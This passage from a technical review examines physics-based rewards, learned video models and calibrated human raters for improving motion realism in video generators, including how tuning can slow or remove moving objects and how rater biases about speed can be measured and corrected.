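With both terms, the reward stage improved five measures of accuracy by an average of 9.75%. On harder scenes, with higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps, the gain was 8.6%. The version without the second term also improved, by 8.1%, and had the lowest acceleration error of all the methods tested, but its objects tended to vanish. A developer who looked only at these scores could easily miss that. Even the full method reduced average speed by 30%, which could be partly a correction and partly a milder form of the same problem.

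On 361 videos of real drops, the average gain was 4.15%. Most of the gain came from greater overlap between the generated and real objects, which rose from 1.98% to 2.35%. The velocity error fell by 2.4% and the path error by 1%.

Developers can also penalize slow motion directly. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does this with one of its six reward models, but a learned judge gives the score without measuring the fall.

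### Rewards for matching a reference

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) reward a generator for matching one simulated fall. They also supplied the 361 real drops. Volunteers hung household objects on thin wires and filmed them at 120 frames per second after release.

"PISA Experiments" describes training Open-Sora 1.2 on 5,000 simulated clips of objects dropped from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, then tuning it with one of three rewards. Each reward compares the generated clip with a simulated clip that starts from the same image. One measures how much the object's outlines overlap, another compares optical flow, and the third compares estimated depth. All three are sensitive to the strength of gravity in the generated clip. A ball should fall 44 centimetres in the first 0.3 seconds, but under lunar gravity it would fall only 7, so the clip would not match the simulation.

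On the real drops, training on simulated clips cut the average path error from 0.175 to 0.076, and the flow and depth rewards reduced it further, to 0.067. Most of the improvement therefore came from correct examples, as it did for the adapter trained on 100 clips. The best of the eight generators without this training scored 0.138. Le and colleagues' tuned generator had a path error of about 0.17 on the same videos, close to Open-Sora's before training, though the two groups may have tested their models differently.

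The training didn't generalize well. When objects fell from greater heights or further from the camera than in training, the average error in fall time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. Even the smaller error matters, because a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, and adding 0.09 seconds corresponds to gravity of 6.8 m/s² instead of 9.8 m/s². The tuned generator still made some objects blurry, or made them disappear after a collision.

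Newer work has found larger gains from the reward itself. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) compare generated motion with reference videos of collisions, pendulums, falls and rolling objects in *PhysRVG*. They collected about 700 clips from games, the internet and their own recordings, and set aside about 50 for testing. Annotators marked each object's position in the first frame, and a program tracked it from there. The reward is the negative of the average distance between the generated and reference paths.

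This reward cut the path error from 46 pixels to 17, and adding ordinary training on the clips where the generator did worst cut it to 15. But the generator also learned to favour simple straight motion and avoid collisions, until the researchers gave more weight to the frames around each collision. The extra weight lowered the average path error only from 15.4 to 15.0, so a serious fault again had little effect on the average.

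*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) tested eight recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, against simulated falls, bounces and collisions. Every generator had its largest 3D path error in free fall, although free fall involves only one moving object. This may be because an early mistake affects every later position. Generators whose frames looked most like the simulator's tended to have the least accurate paths.

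Jain and Wu then trained Wan 2.2 5B on 5,000 simulated clips, without a reward stage. The 3D path error fell by about 20%, while the similarity of the frames hardly changed. They chose the best version of the model using the same 100 scenes they used to measure the result, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

### A physical score for human movement

*PhyMotion* (2026) describes a reward for videos of people. A program estimates the person's 3D body pose in each frame, and the researchers transfer the motion to a human model in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The reward is the average of three scores:

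- body motion, which falls if joints move too fast, bend too far or pass through the body
- contact, which falls if feet slide, float or sink into the ground, or if the person is off balance
- dynamics, which falls if the movement would need unrealistic forces or effort

Nobody has to label clips for training. The researchers used about 21,000 text prompts describing human movement, and tuning took two and a half days on eight GPUs.

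They then checked whether the score agreed with people. Six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of clips of human movement and chose which was better in body structure, balance and naturalness of motion, or marked a tie. When they chose a winner, the physical score agreed with them about 80% of the time, while most other automatic measures agreed 50% to 66% of the time. Across all three questions, the physical score's correlation with human judgments was 0.376, compared with 0.161 for the motion score from VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human choices.

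The result may be somewhat inflated. The researchers report removing pairs in which both clips already scored very high on physical feasibility, so they chose the test cases partly by using the score being tested. The annotators were research assistants in their laboratory.

To test whether people liked the tuned generator, the researchers collected choices on a separate set of 1,487 pairs and converted them into Elo ratings, where a larger gap means that people are more likely to prefer the higher-rated model. The tuned model scored 1621 and the original 1553, which implies that people would prefer the tuned model's clip about 60% of the time. Wan 2.2 14B, a much larger model, scored 1604, too close to the tuned model for a clear ranking.

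Physical rewards and human preferences therefore agree about floating feet, impossible joints and lost balance. This supports the view that people are good judges of visible physics errors, but it is little evidence of whether they notice subtler timing errors.

*PhyMotion* also compares its reward with one learned from human choices. The researchers tuned the same generator with each reward and scored the results automatically. VideoPhy is a separate automated judge of physical commonsense.

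| Version of the generator | Amount of movement | VideoAlign motion score | VideoPhy physics score | PhyMotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.631 | 1.241 | 4.06 | 0.871 |
| Tuned with VideoAlign | 0.570 | 1.549 | 4.12 | 0.878 |
| Tuned with PhyMotion | 0.411 | 1.313 | 4.29 | 0.902 |

As expected, each reward improved its own score most. Tuning with the physical reward led to a higher VideoPhy score but also reduced movement much more. The human ranking didn't include the version tuned with VideoAlign, so we don't know which version people would prefer.

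The formulas partly explain the loss of movement, because they set only upper limits on joint speed, force and effort. If a person moves at half speed, joint velocities halve and accelerations fall to a quarter. The effort score multiplies estimated joint torque by speed, so effort per second falls to an eighth. A slow movement, even if it is wrong, is therefore less likely to lose points than a fast one.

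To check for this, the researchers asked three people to judge the pace of 500 clips, half from each model. The share judged too slow rose from 3% to 8% after tuning, while the share judged too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%. According to an automated judge, the tuned generator also completed the requested action more often, in 21.5% of clips instead of 13.9%. So the generator didn't simply learn to keep its subjects still, although the researchers found some clips in which it avoided difficult movements. The three raters may have missed some of the slowing, since viewers in the jumping experiment were more forgiving of slow jumps than of fast ones.

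### Errors in tracking and scale

Measurements of generated clips also contain errors, and acceleration is especially hard to measure from frame to frame. If a tracker misplaces a ball by about a centimetre at random in each frame, an acceleration calculated from three successive frames at 16 frames per second will typically be off by about 6 m/s², more than half the acceleration due to gravity.

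Timing a complete fall is more reliable. In a two-metre drop filmed at 24 frames per second, misjudging the landing by one frame gives an effective gravity of 8.6 or 11.2 m/s² instead of 9.81. The method is accurate enough to detect lunar gravity, but not to distinguish how a wooden ball should fall from how a polystyrene one should.

Estimating depth is another weak point. Jain and Wu's 3D error divides an object's distance from the correct path by how far it should have moved. With perfect measurement, an object that should fall but stays in place would score no more than 1. Yet every generator averaged about 2 or higher, and each did worst on free fall. Objects may fly far off course in some clips, but errors in estimated depth probably also raise the scores.

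As in the gravity experiments, a picture may not show the scale of the scene, and an object that is larger and further away than it looks takes longer to land. Li, Michel and colleagues simulated scenes with this ambiguity, placing objects between 2 and 18 metres from the camera. All distances were equally likely, and the square of the fall time increases linearly with distance, so within the possible range a fall time twice as long as another should be twice as common.

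After training on these scenes, the generator made 128 clips from each of 50 images. Its paths generally matched a real fall at some distance from the camera, but the distribution of fall times failed a statistical test for all 50 images. The test doesn't measure the size of the mismatch. A robot that plans for several possible outcomes needs accurate probabilities for them as well as realistic individual falls.

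NewtonRewards' residual has the advantage of working without a known scale, because a fall with constant acceleration still gives zero when every distance is doubled. For the same reason, it can't identify the correct strength of gravity. A reward that compares a clip with a reference can do so only if the reference has the right scale. If several scales fit the picture, that reward penalizes falls that would be correct at scales other than the reference's.

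### What simulators leave out

Li, Michel and colleagues assume that gravity is the only force acting on a falling object. For the polystyrene sphere in the earlier experiment, a simulator without air resistance would make the acceleration about 15% too high. Viewers preferred an acceleration about 30% too low, so the simulator would also be wrong, but by about half as much.

Jain and Wu's simulator, Bullet, slows objects with a general damping setting that removes about a tenth of their speed per second, whatever their weight or shape. The setting lowers effective gravity by only about 1% in Jain and Wu's short drops, but it would be far too weak to reproduce the air resistance on a light ball that falls two metres.

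How high a ball bounces depends on properties that a picture may not show. A ball that keeps 60% of its speed when it bounces rises to 36% of its original height, while one that keeps 80% rises to 64%. Both are physically possible, but a reward based on one simulated bounce penalizes the other. Jain and Wu acknowledge this, and say that their benchmark measures agreement with a reference rather than physical plausibility in general. Some of the reference footage in *PhysRVG* comes from games, whose physics needn't be realistic.

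These methods also cover only a small part of what happens in videos. NewtonRewards assumes constant forces, so it would penalize an accurate video of a pendulum, whose acceleration changes throughout its swing. Jain and Wu's tasks involve only rigid objects. *PhyMotion* doesn't model the objects that people handle, and its standard version assumes flat ground.

In *PhysMaster*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both automatic and human labels. For falling objects, they generated two clips from the same image, and a program chose the one closer to a simulation. For a wider range of scenes, including fluids, heat and light, they had no simulation to compare against, so they used 500 human labels. Raters therefore remain necessary for the kinds of motion that are hardest to measure.

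### Measuring and correcting the errors

Supporters of physical rewards can reply that developers can measure and correct many of these errors. A simulator records the exact position of every object, so developers can run a tracker on simulated clips and compare its measurements with the true positions. If the tracker consistently detects landings one frame late, they can subtract a frame. Averaging over many clips reduces random errors.

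Some researchers have run such checks. Jain and Wu shifted points by known amounts and found that their 3D measure responded equally to movement across the picture and movement toward or away from the camera, while a 2D measure missed movement toward or away from the camera. *PhyMotion* took 240 pairs of motions with known 3D positions, turned them into videos, and recovered the body positions from those videos. Scores from the recovered positions had a correlation of 0.874 with scores from the known positions overall, but only 0.790 for contact with the ground.

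Six recordings of people climbing stairs got an average contact score of 0.75 because of a known fault in the simulator, which modeled the floor as flat. The score rose to 0.90 when the researchers added the staircase. Developers can also correct for air resistance if they know an object's size and weight.

These checks don't fully answer the objection, because a tracker can be accurate on ordinary clips and fail on the unusual ones that training produces. NewtonRewards' residual works well for a visible ball in smooth flight, but training on it alone produced balls that disappeared. Programs that estimate body positions may also hide faults by turning a badly drawn body into a normal one. In a test with 50 severely distorted clips and 50 clean ones, *PhyMotion* ranked a clean clip above a distorted one about 91% of the time, so some distorted bodies still score well.

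Developers can reduce this risk by checking clips from the tuned generator with measurements that weren't part of the reward. For a falling ball, they could check that it doesn't vanish before it lands, and measure how long it takes to fall from heights that weren't in the training data.

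## Real footage, learned video models and calibrated raters as correctives

A program can time a falling ball, but it has no formula for how a flame should flicker or how an egg should spread in a hot pan. Developers can compare such scenes with plentiful real footage, or with the predictions of video models that have learned what comes next in footage like this. Raters can help too, if developers know how far to trust their answers.

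### Preference pairs from real footage

*RDPO* uses real footage to build preference pairs for training a video generator. It adds heavy noise to a real clip and has the generator remove it, which produces a clip that keeps much of the real motion but takes its style from the generator. This clip is the winner, and the loser is a clip that the same generator makes from pure noise. Direct preference optimization then trains the generator to favour the winners. If the winner were an unaltered real clip, it would also differ from the loser in sharpness, colour and camera work, and the generator might learn to copy the look of real video instead of its motion. Using the redrawn clip reduces this problem.

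The amount of noise determines how much of the real video remains. In the first round of training, the generator started 42 steps from the end of a 50-step process. If the steps are evenly spaced, that starting point is 16% real video and 84% noise. The second round started 40 steps from the end, which keeps slightly more of the real video.

The gains are small. On the Physics-IQ benchmark, the score of the generator LTX-2B rose from 24.40 to 25.21 after one round and to 25.66 after three. The developers alternated the preference steps with ordinary training on real videos. After one round, the score was 24.71 with preference steps alone and 24.63 with ordinary training alone.

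This complicates the paper's comparison with human labels. Training the same generator on 1,000 pairs labelled by expert annotators gave a score of 24.70. *RDPO* presents its 25.21 as the better result, but that score includes the ordinary training. Without it, 8,000 automatic pairs gave a score only 0.01 points higher than the human-labelled pairs did. If the human-labelled run also left out ordinary training, the two sets did about equally well, and each human-labelled pair helped more on average. However, the human labelling took about ten times as long. Combining both kinds of pairs gave 25.25.

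The developers also had people check the automatic pairs. The less noise the developers had added to the real video, the more often people agreed that the redrawn clip had better physics. This is reassuring about visible faults, but people who misjudge speed would also misjudge it in these checks.

### Slow motion in the training footage

Events in front of a camera obey physics, but the clip may not if it has been slowed down, reversed, or altered with computer effects. *RDPO*'s method would probably preserve slow motion, because it keeps the broad movement of the source clip.

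Suppose a generator already makes things fall at the right speed, and it is trained on pairs in which the real clip is always preferred to the generated one. Suppose also that one real clip in ten plays at 40% of normal speed, so that objects in it fall as if gravity were 1.6 metres per second squared. In the other nine pairs, objects fall equally fast in both clips, so these pairs don't affect the speed of falls. The only training signal about speed would then favour slow motion, even though no rater was involved.

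Altered playback speed is easier to detect and correct than a rater's mistaken belief. *The Pulse of Motion* (2026), a paper on measuring a video's physical frame rate from the movement in it, cites a 2004 program for detecting slow-motion replays in sports broadcasts. Developers could use such programs to remove slow clips.

Another option is to keep the slow-motion clips and label their speed. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a generator that learns from a large collection of slow-motion video and takes playback speed as an input, from normal speed down to a hundredth of it. This lets a generator learn fine detail from a slow-motion splash without learning that water normally falls slowly. The paper also calls people's sense of time in videos "remarkably malleable", which is a reason not to have raters label speed by eye.

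### Better physics, wrong scene

A clip can also have better physics because it shows something other than what the prompt asked for. In *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a pair for which the prompt called for a slice of lemon, but the clip with the more convincing sinking and bubbles showed a whole one. Unlike in *RDPO*, a generator made both clips in each pair, and an automated judge chose the one with better physics. A second program scored how well each clip matched its prompt.

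In 51.5% of the researchers' 10,000 pairs, the video that won on physics matched the prompt less well than the loser. That is close to the 50% expected if physics and prompt match were unrelated, although the researchers see it as a systematic conflict between physics and meaning. A physics label therefore gives almost no information about how well a video matches the prompt, so training a generator on such labels does little to teach it to follow the prompt.

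Their remedy, PSDPO, gives less weight to pairs in conflict. If ΔS is the winner's prompt score minus the loser's, the weight is

1 if ΔS ≥ 0, and exp(ΔS/0.02) if ΔS < 0

A winner that trails by 0.01 keeps 61% of its weight, and one that trails by 0.05 keeps 8%. The researchers leave out the conflicting pairs for the first 1,000 of 3,000 training steps.

| Version of Wan 1.3B | Physics score (1–5) | Prompt-matching score (VBench) |
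|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.675 | 76.65 |
| After ordinary training on 10,000 captioned videos | 3.743 | 77.51 |
| Then tuned on unweighted pairs | 3.755 | 77.01 |
| Or tuned with PSDPO | 3.775 | 78.25 |

The weights preserved adherence to the prompt, as intended. But about two-thirds of the total gain in physics came from ordinary training on real video, before any preference tuning.

Pairs made from real footage may have less trouble with prompts, since the caption describes the footage that the winner came from.

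### Choosing the clip that a video model can predict

Developers can also improve a generator's output without retraining it. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this using V-JEPA 2, the video network that NewtonRewards also uses. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting a numerical description of hidden parts of videos rather than their exact pixels, which encourages it to track objects and movement instead of fine texture.

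Their method, WMReward, slides a window of 16 frames along a generated clip. V-JEPA 2 sees the first eight frames and predicts the description of the next eight. The difference between the prediction and the actual description is the clip's surprise:

surprise = average over windows of (1 − cosine similarity)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction. The researchers generate 16 clips and keep the least surprising one. They can also steer the generator toward low surprise while it removes noise.

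Using both selection and steering, the generator MAGI-1 won the 2025 Physics-IQ challenge, scoring 62.64% at continuing three seconds of real video. The same method scored 37.39% when starting from a single image. In the researchers' own tests on continuing video, MAGI-1 scored 55.22 without help, 60.34 with selection, and 62.00 with selection and steering. Steering alone did not help, with a score of 55.02.

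Making a video this way takes a lot of computing time. One ordinary clip took about four and a half minutes on eight high-end processors. Generating 16 candidates one after another would take about 71 minutes, and steering them all would take almost six hours.

Five people compared clips selected by V-JEPA 2 with ordinary ones. For MAGI-1's video continuations, they judged the selected clip more physically plausible in 55% of the comparisons where they had a preference. Selection can weaken the match to the prompt, because V-JEPA 2 doesn't take the prompt as input. When MAGI-1 generated videos from text, selection raised the share of clips that passed an automated physics check from 25.0% to 33.1%, but lowered the share that passed a check against the prompt from 54.4% to 44.8%.

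### Predictable but wrong, surprising but right

A video with incorrect physics can still produce low surprise. Eight frames at 24 frames per second last a third of a second, long enough to show how fast a ball is accelerating. If the ball falls under half of normal gravity, V-JEPA 2 may predict the rest of the slow fall quite well. The Physics-IQ gains are evidence against a general preference for slow motion, since clips lose points when events happen at the wrong time. But the benchmark covers many kinds of events, so it could hide an error in how objects fall.

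Tests have also shown the opposite mistake. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found that the method often fails on abrupt events that are physically correct but hard to predict, such as liquid overflowing from a bottle or a lit match bursting a balloon. Such events are common in kitchens. The method also has trouble with mirrors and siphons, and V-JEPA 2 represents weight and friction only to a limited extent.

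*PHYPROBE* tested the surprise score on pairs of videos, one real and one generated, that started from the same frame. The real video scored as less surprising in only 33.3% of pairs. Generated clips may be smoother or calmer than real ones, which would make them easier to predict. If so, selecting for low surprise could reduce movement, much as choosing cleaner clips did in the experiments with human raters.

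Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this in *GEOPHYS*. They compared several programs for choosing among 16 clips, and those with higher Physics-IQ scores tended to choose clips with less movement. The researchers interpret this as removing spurious motion, which is plausible because the same clips matched the real events better.

Their own program uses networks trained only on still images. It describes each frame as a list of numbers, then measures how smoothly those numbers change. Choosing from the same candidates, it scored 64.50 on Physics-IQ and WMReward scored 62.29, while always picking the best candidate would have scored 72.9. But the program gives a clip the same score forwards and backwards, so it can't tell milk pouring into a glass from milk flowing back into the jug, which people can do easily. On IntPhys 2, a test with possible and impossible versions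 of the same scene, people were right 96.4% of the time and V-JEPA 2 was right 57.5% of the time.

A video generator's likelihood estimates are no more reliable as a guide to physics. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of clips that look alike except that one breaks a physical law. They added noise to both clips and checked which one a generator restored more accurately, as a sign of which it assigns a higher likelihood. Across 12 generators, the average error rate ranged from 44% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. This matters for *RDPO* because the generator redraws the real footage and may replace correct details with mistakes.

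### Human scores with fixed ends

*PHYPROBE* combines real footage, a learned video model and human ratings. Its developers left a large pretrained network unchanged and trained a small network on top of it. The small network gives each clip a violation score s, with 0 for sound physics and 1 for a clear violation. Training tries to reduce three losses:

- **Ranking loss:** this applies the Bradley-Terry rule to sᵢ − sⱼ, which gives the probability that clip i breaks physics more than clip j. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Two real clips count as a tie.
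- **Magnitude loss:** this compares s with a human score y, converted to the same scale. It equals ½(s − y)² for errors up to 0.5 and grows more slowly beyond that, so a few odd ratings don't dominate.
- **Calibration loss:** this is s² for real clips and (s − 1)² for clips with clear violations.

The total is the ranking loss plus 10 times the magnitude loss plus 100 times the calibration loss.

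The developers convert human plausibility ratings to targets on an uneven scale. A clip rated 5 out of 5 gets a target of 0, a clip rated 4 gets 0.5, and lower ratings get targets above 0.5. They reason that people notice only fairly large faults, so even one lost point means something is clearly wrong. No human rating converts to a target between 0 and 0.5, and the developers say that scores in this range are unvalidated. A ball that falls at half of normal gravity and still gets a 5 from raters has the same target as a correct fall.

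They also criticise human scores for bunching in the middle because annotators avoid the ends of the scale. They support their claim that people catch only obvious violations with studies of altered photographs, shadows, reflections and artificial faces, none of which involve moving objects. The experiments with falling spheres and edited throws would have been better evidence.

The table shows how often each judge picked the clip with better physics, according to human scores or to which clip was real. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

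| Judge | Real or generated, same first frame | Real or generated, unrelated scenes | Two generated clips, same prompt | Two generated clips, unrelated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PHYPROBE* | 98.0% | 98.9% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 86.2% | 70.5% | 73.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 surprise | 33.3% | 49.0% | 46.3% | 45.5% |

The near-perfect scores are for telling real video from generated video, which a program might do from texture alone. Preference tuning usually needs a judge that can compare two clips generated from the same prompt. On that task, *PHYPROBE* was right about two-thirds of the time, behind Gemini.

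When the developers removed the calibration loss, accuracy on unrelated real and generated clips dropped from 98.9% to 68.7%, but the scores' correlation with people's rose from 0.29 to 0.36 on one dataset and from 0.60 to 0.66 on another. So the fixed ends reduce the judge's agreement with people, perhaps because they correct some of the raters' errors, or perhaps because they train the judge to recognise generated video. The developers acknowledge that they can't fully separate physics from picture quality, and know of no benchmark with reliable human labels that would let them. The look-alike pairs in *LikePhys* could serve as a partial test, since the simulator determines which clip is wrong.

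Raters still strongly influence the result. The two datasets with human physics scores supplied 47% of the training samples, and the developers say that *PHYPROBE* approximates how strongly a person would perceive a violation. The real clips introduce a bias of their own, because a slow-motion clip among them would also get a target of 0.

### Training raters to agree

Developers who rely on raters often train them first, but this mostly teaches raters to agree with one another. *RoboJudge* (2026) describes four practice rounds for annotators of robot videos, each using 100 clips. Reviewers checked the annotators' scores against written definitions and gave feedback. By the last round, two annotators gave the same score 52.9% of the time, up from 32.8%, and the average gap between their scores had fallen from 0.98 to 0.58 on a five-point scale. Such training reduces random error, but greater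 agreement wouldn't reveal a mistake that the annotators share.

Filtering raters by agreement can make a shared bias worse. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people, showed them examples of different levels of realism, and had each rate about 13 clips. They guarded against tiredness and carelessness with measures such as random clip order and hidden model names. They then removed low-quality ratings, which they identified partly by how well raters agreed with their peers. When they split the remaining ratings in half, both halves ranked the generators almost identically.

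But if most raters share an error, as people in the laboratory did about polystyrene spheres, a peer filter tends to remove the few who are right, and both halves of the data will contain the same error. The filter may also remove useful disagreement. Pothiraj and colleagues found that their raters agreed less about physics than about anything else, and that ratings became noisier when clips broke physical laws.

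### Testing raters on clips with known physics

To find a bias that raters share, developers need clips for which they already know the answer. *Ego2Act* (2026), a benchmark of first-person videos, mixes six real recordings with 18 generated clips in each test case. Before scoring, annotators talk through the rules and practise on five videos, some of them real. Developers can use ratings of real clips to measure how often a rater objects to correct physics. But the benchmark's final human score on each question is an unweighted average of the ratings, so each annotator's habits count equally.

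To measure how often people accept wrong physics, developers need clips with known faults, which unaltered real footage can't provide. They could make such clips by slowing or reversing real footage, whether of a flame or a falling ball. *LikePhys* offers simulated clips of cloth, water and shadows, with one deliberate fault in each incorrect clip.

In an example with invented numbers, three raters watch real clips of soup pouring into a bowl, and each picks the slowest and fastest playback speeds that look natural, where 1 is the true speed. The middle of this range shows a rater's bias, and its width shows their tolerance. The raters then do the same for a generated clip.

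| Rater | Natural range, real clips | Midpoint, real clips | Midpoint, generated clip | Corrected speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1–1.3 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20/1.2 = 1.00 |
| B | 1.1–1.5 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.35/1.3 = 1.04 |
| C | 0.6–1.8 | 1.2 | 1.60 | 1.60/1.2 = 1.33 |

Without calibration, the average midpoint for the generated clip is 1.38, so the developer would conclude that the soup needs to pour 38% faster. But all three raters also want real soup to pour faster than it does. Dividing each rater's midpoint for the generated clip by their midpoint for real clips removes that bias.

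Rater C accepts almost any speed, so C's answer should count for less. If each rater's weight is one divided by the square of their range's width, A gets 78% of the weight, B 20% and C 2%. The weighted average of the corrected speeds is about 1.01, so the soup in the generated clip pours at nearly the right speed. If every rater had a range like C's, the developer should drop the question about speed and ask something the raters can answer, such as whether any soup disappears.

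The correction works only if raters misjudge real and generated soup in the same way. Developers also have to repeat it for each material, because people's bias can differ as much as it did between wood and polystyrene.

Raters' errors are harder to correct in choices between clips than in speed settings. In the earlier example of biased tuning, the raters' scores peaked at gravity of 14.5 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, and testing them on clips with known gravity would reveal this. But to correct a choice between two new clips, the developer would need to know the gravity in each, and would then no longer need a rater to score them. The developer can instead show raters a real clip of the same event next to the generated one and ask which moves faster. Raters then compare two speeds they can see, so their beliefs about the right speed matter much less.

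Calibration also takes many ratings. Suppose a rater picks the wrong clip 65% of the time. After 20 test pairs, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the result is hard to tell from guessing. After 100 pairs it is about 5 points, which is small enough to tell the difference. The participants in *PhyGround* each rated too few clips to be calibrated individually. But if three of each person's clips had been tests, the group would have produced 1,377 test ratings, or about 106 for each of the benchmark's 13 physical laws. That is enough to detect a bias of this size in the group.

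### Physics lessons and slow-motion replay

Teaching raters physics may not help much, since even physics teachers' immediate intuitions about wheels and gyroscopes were no better than students'. Zhang and colleagues' trained annotators also had science or engineering degrees and slow-motion replay, so their results can't show whether the training, the degrees or the replay helped.

Slow-motion replay should help with brief faults, such as a knife passing through a carrot without cutting it. It seems less likely to help raters judge speed, because they have to imagine the motion at its original pace. A frame counter would be more useful for a fall. At 24 frames per second, a correct two-metre drop takes about 15 frames and a drop at half normal gravity takes about 22, so a rater can tell them apart by counting, without having to judge what looks natural. Counting doesn't help with a flame,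 since no one knows how many frames a flicker should last.
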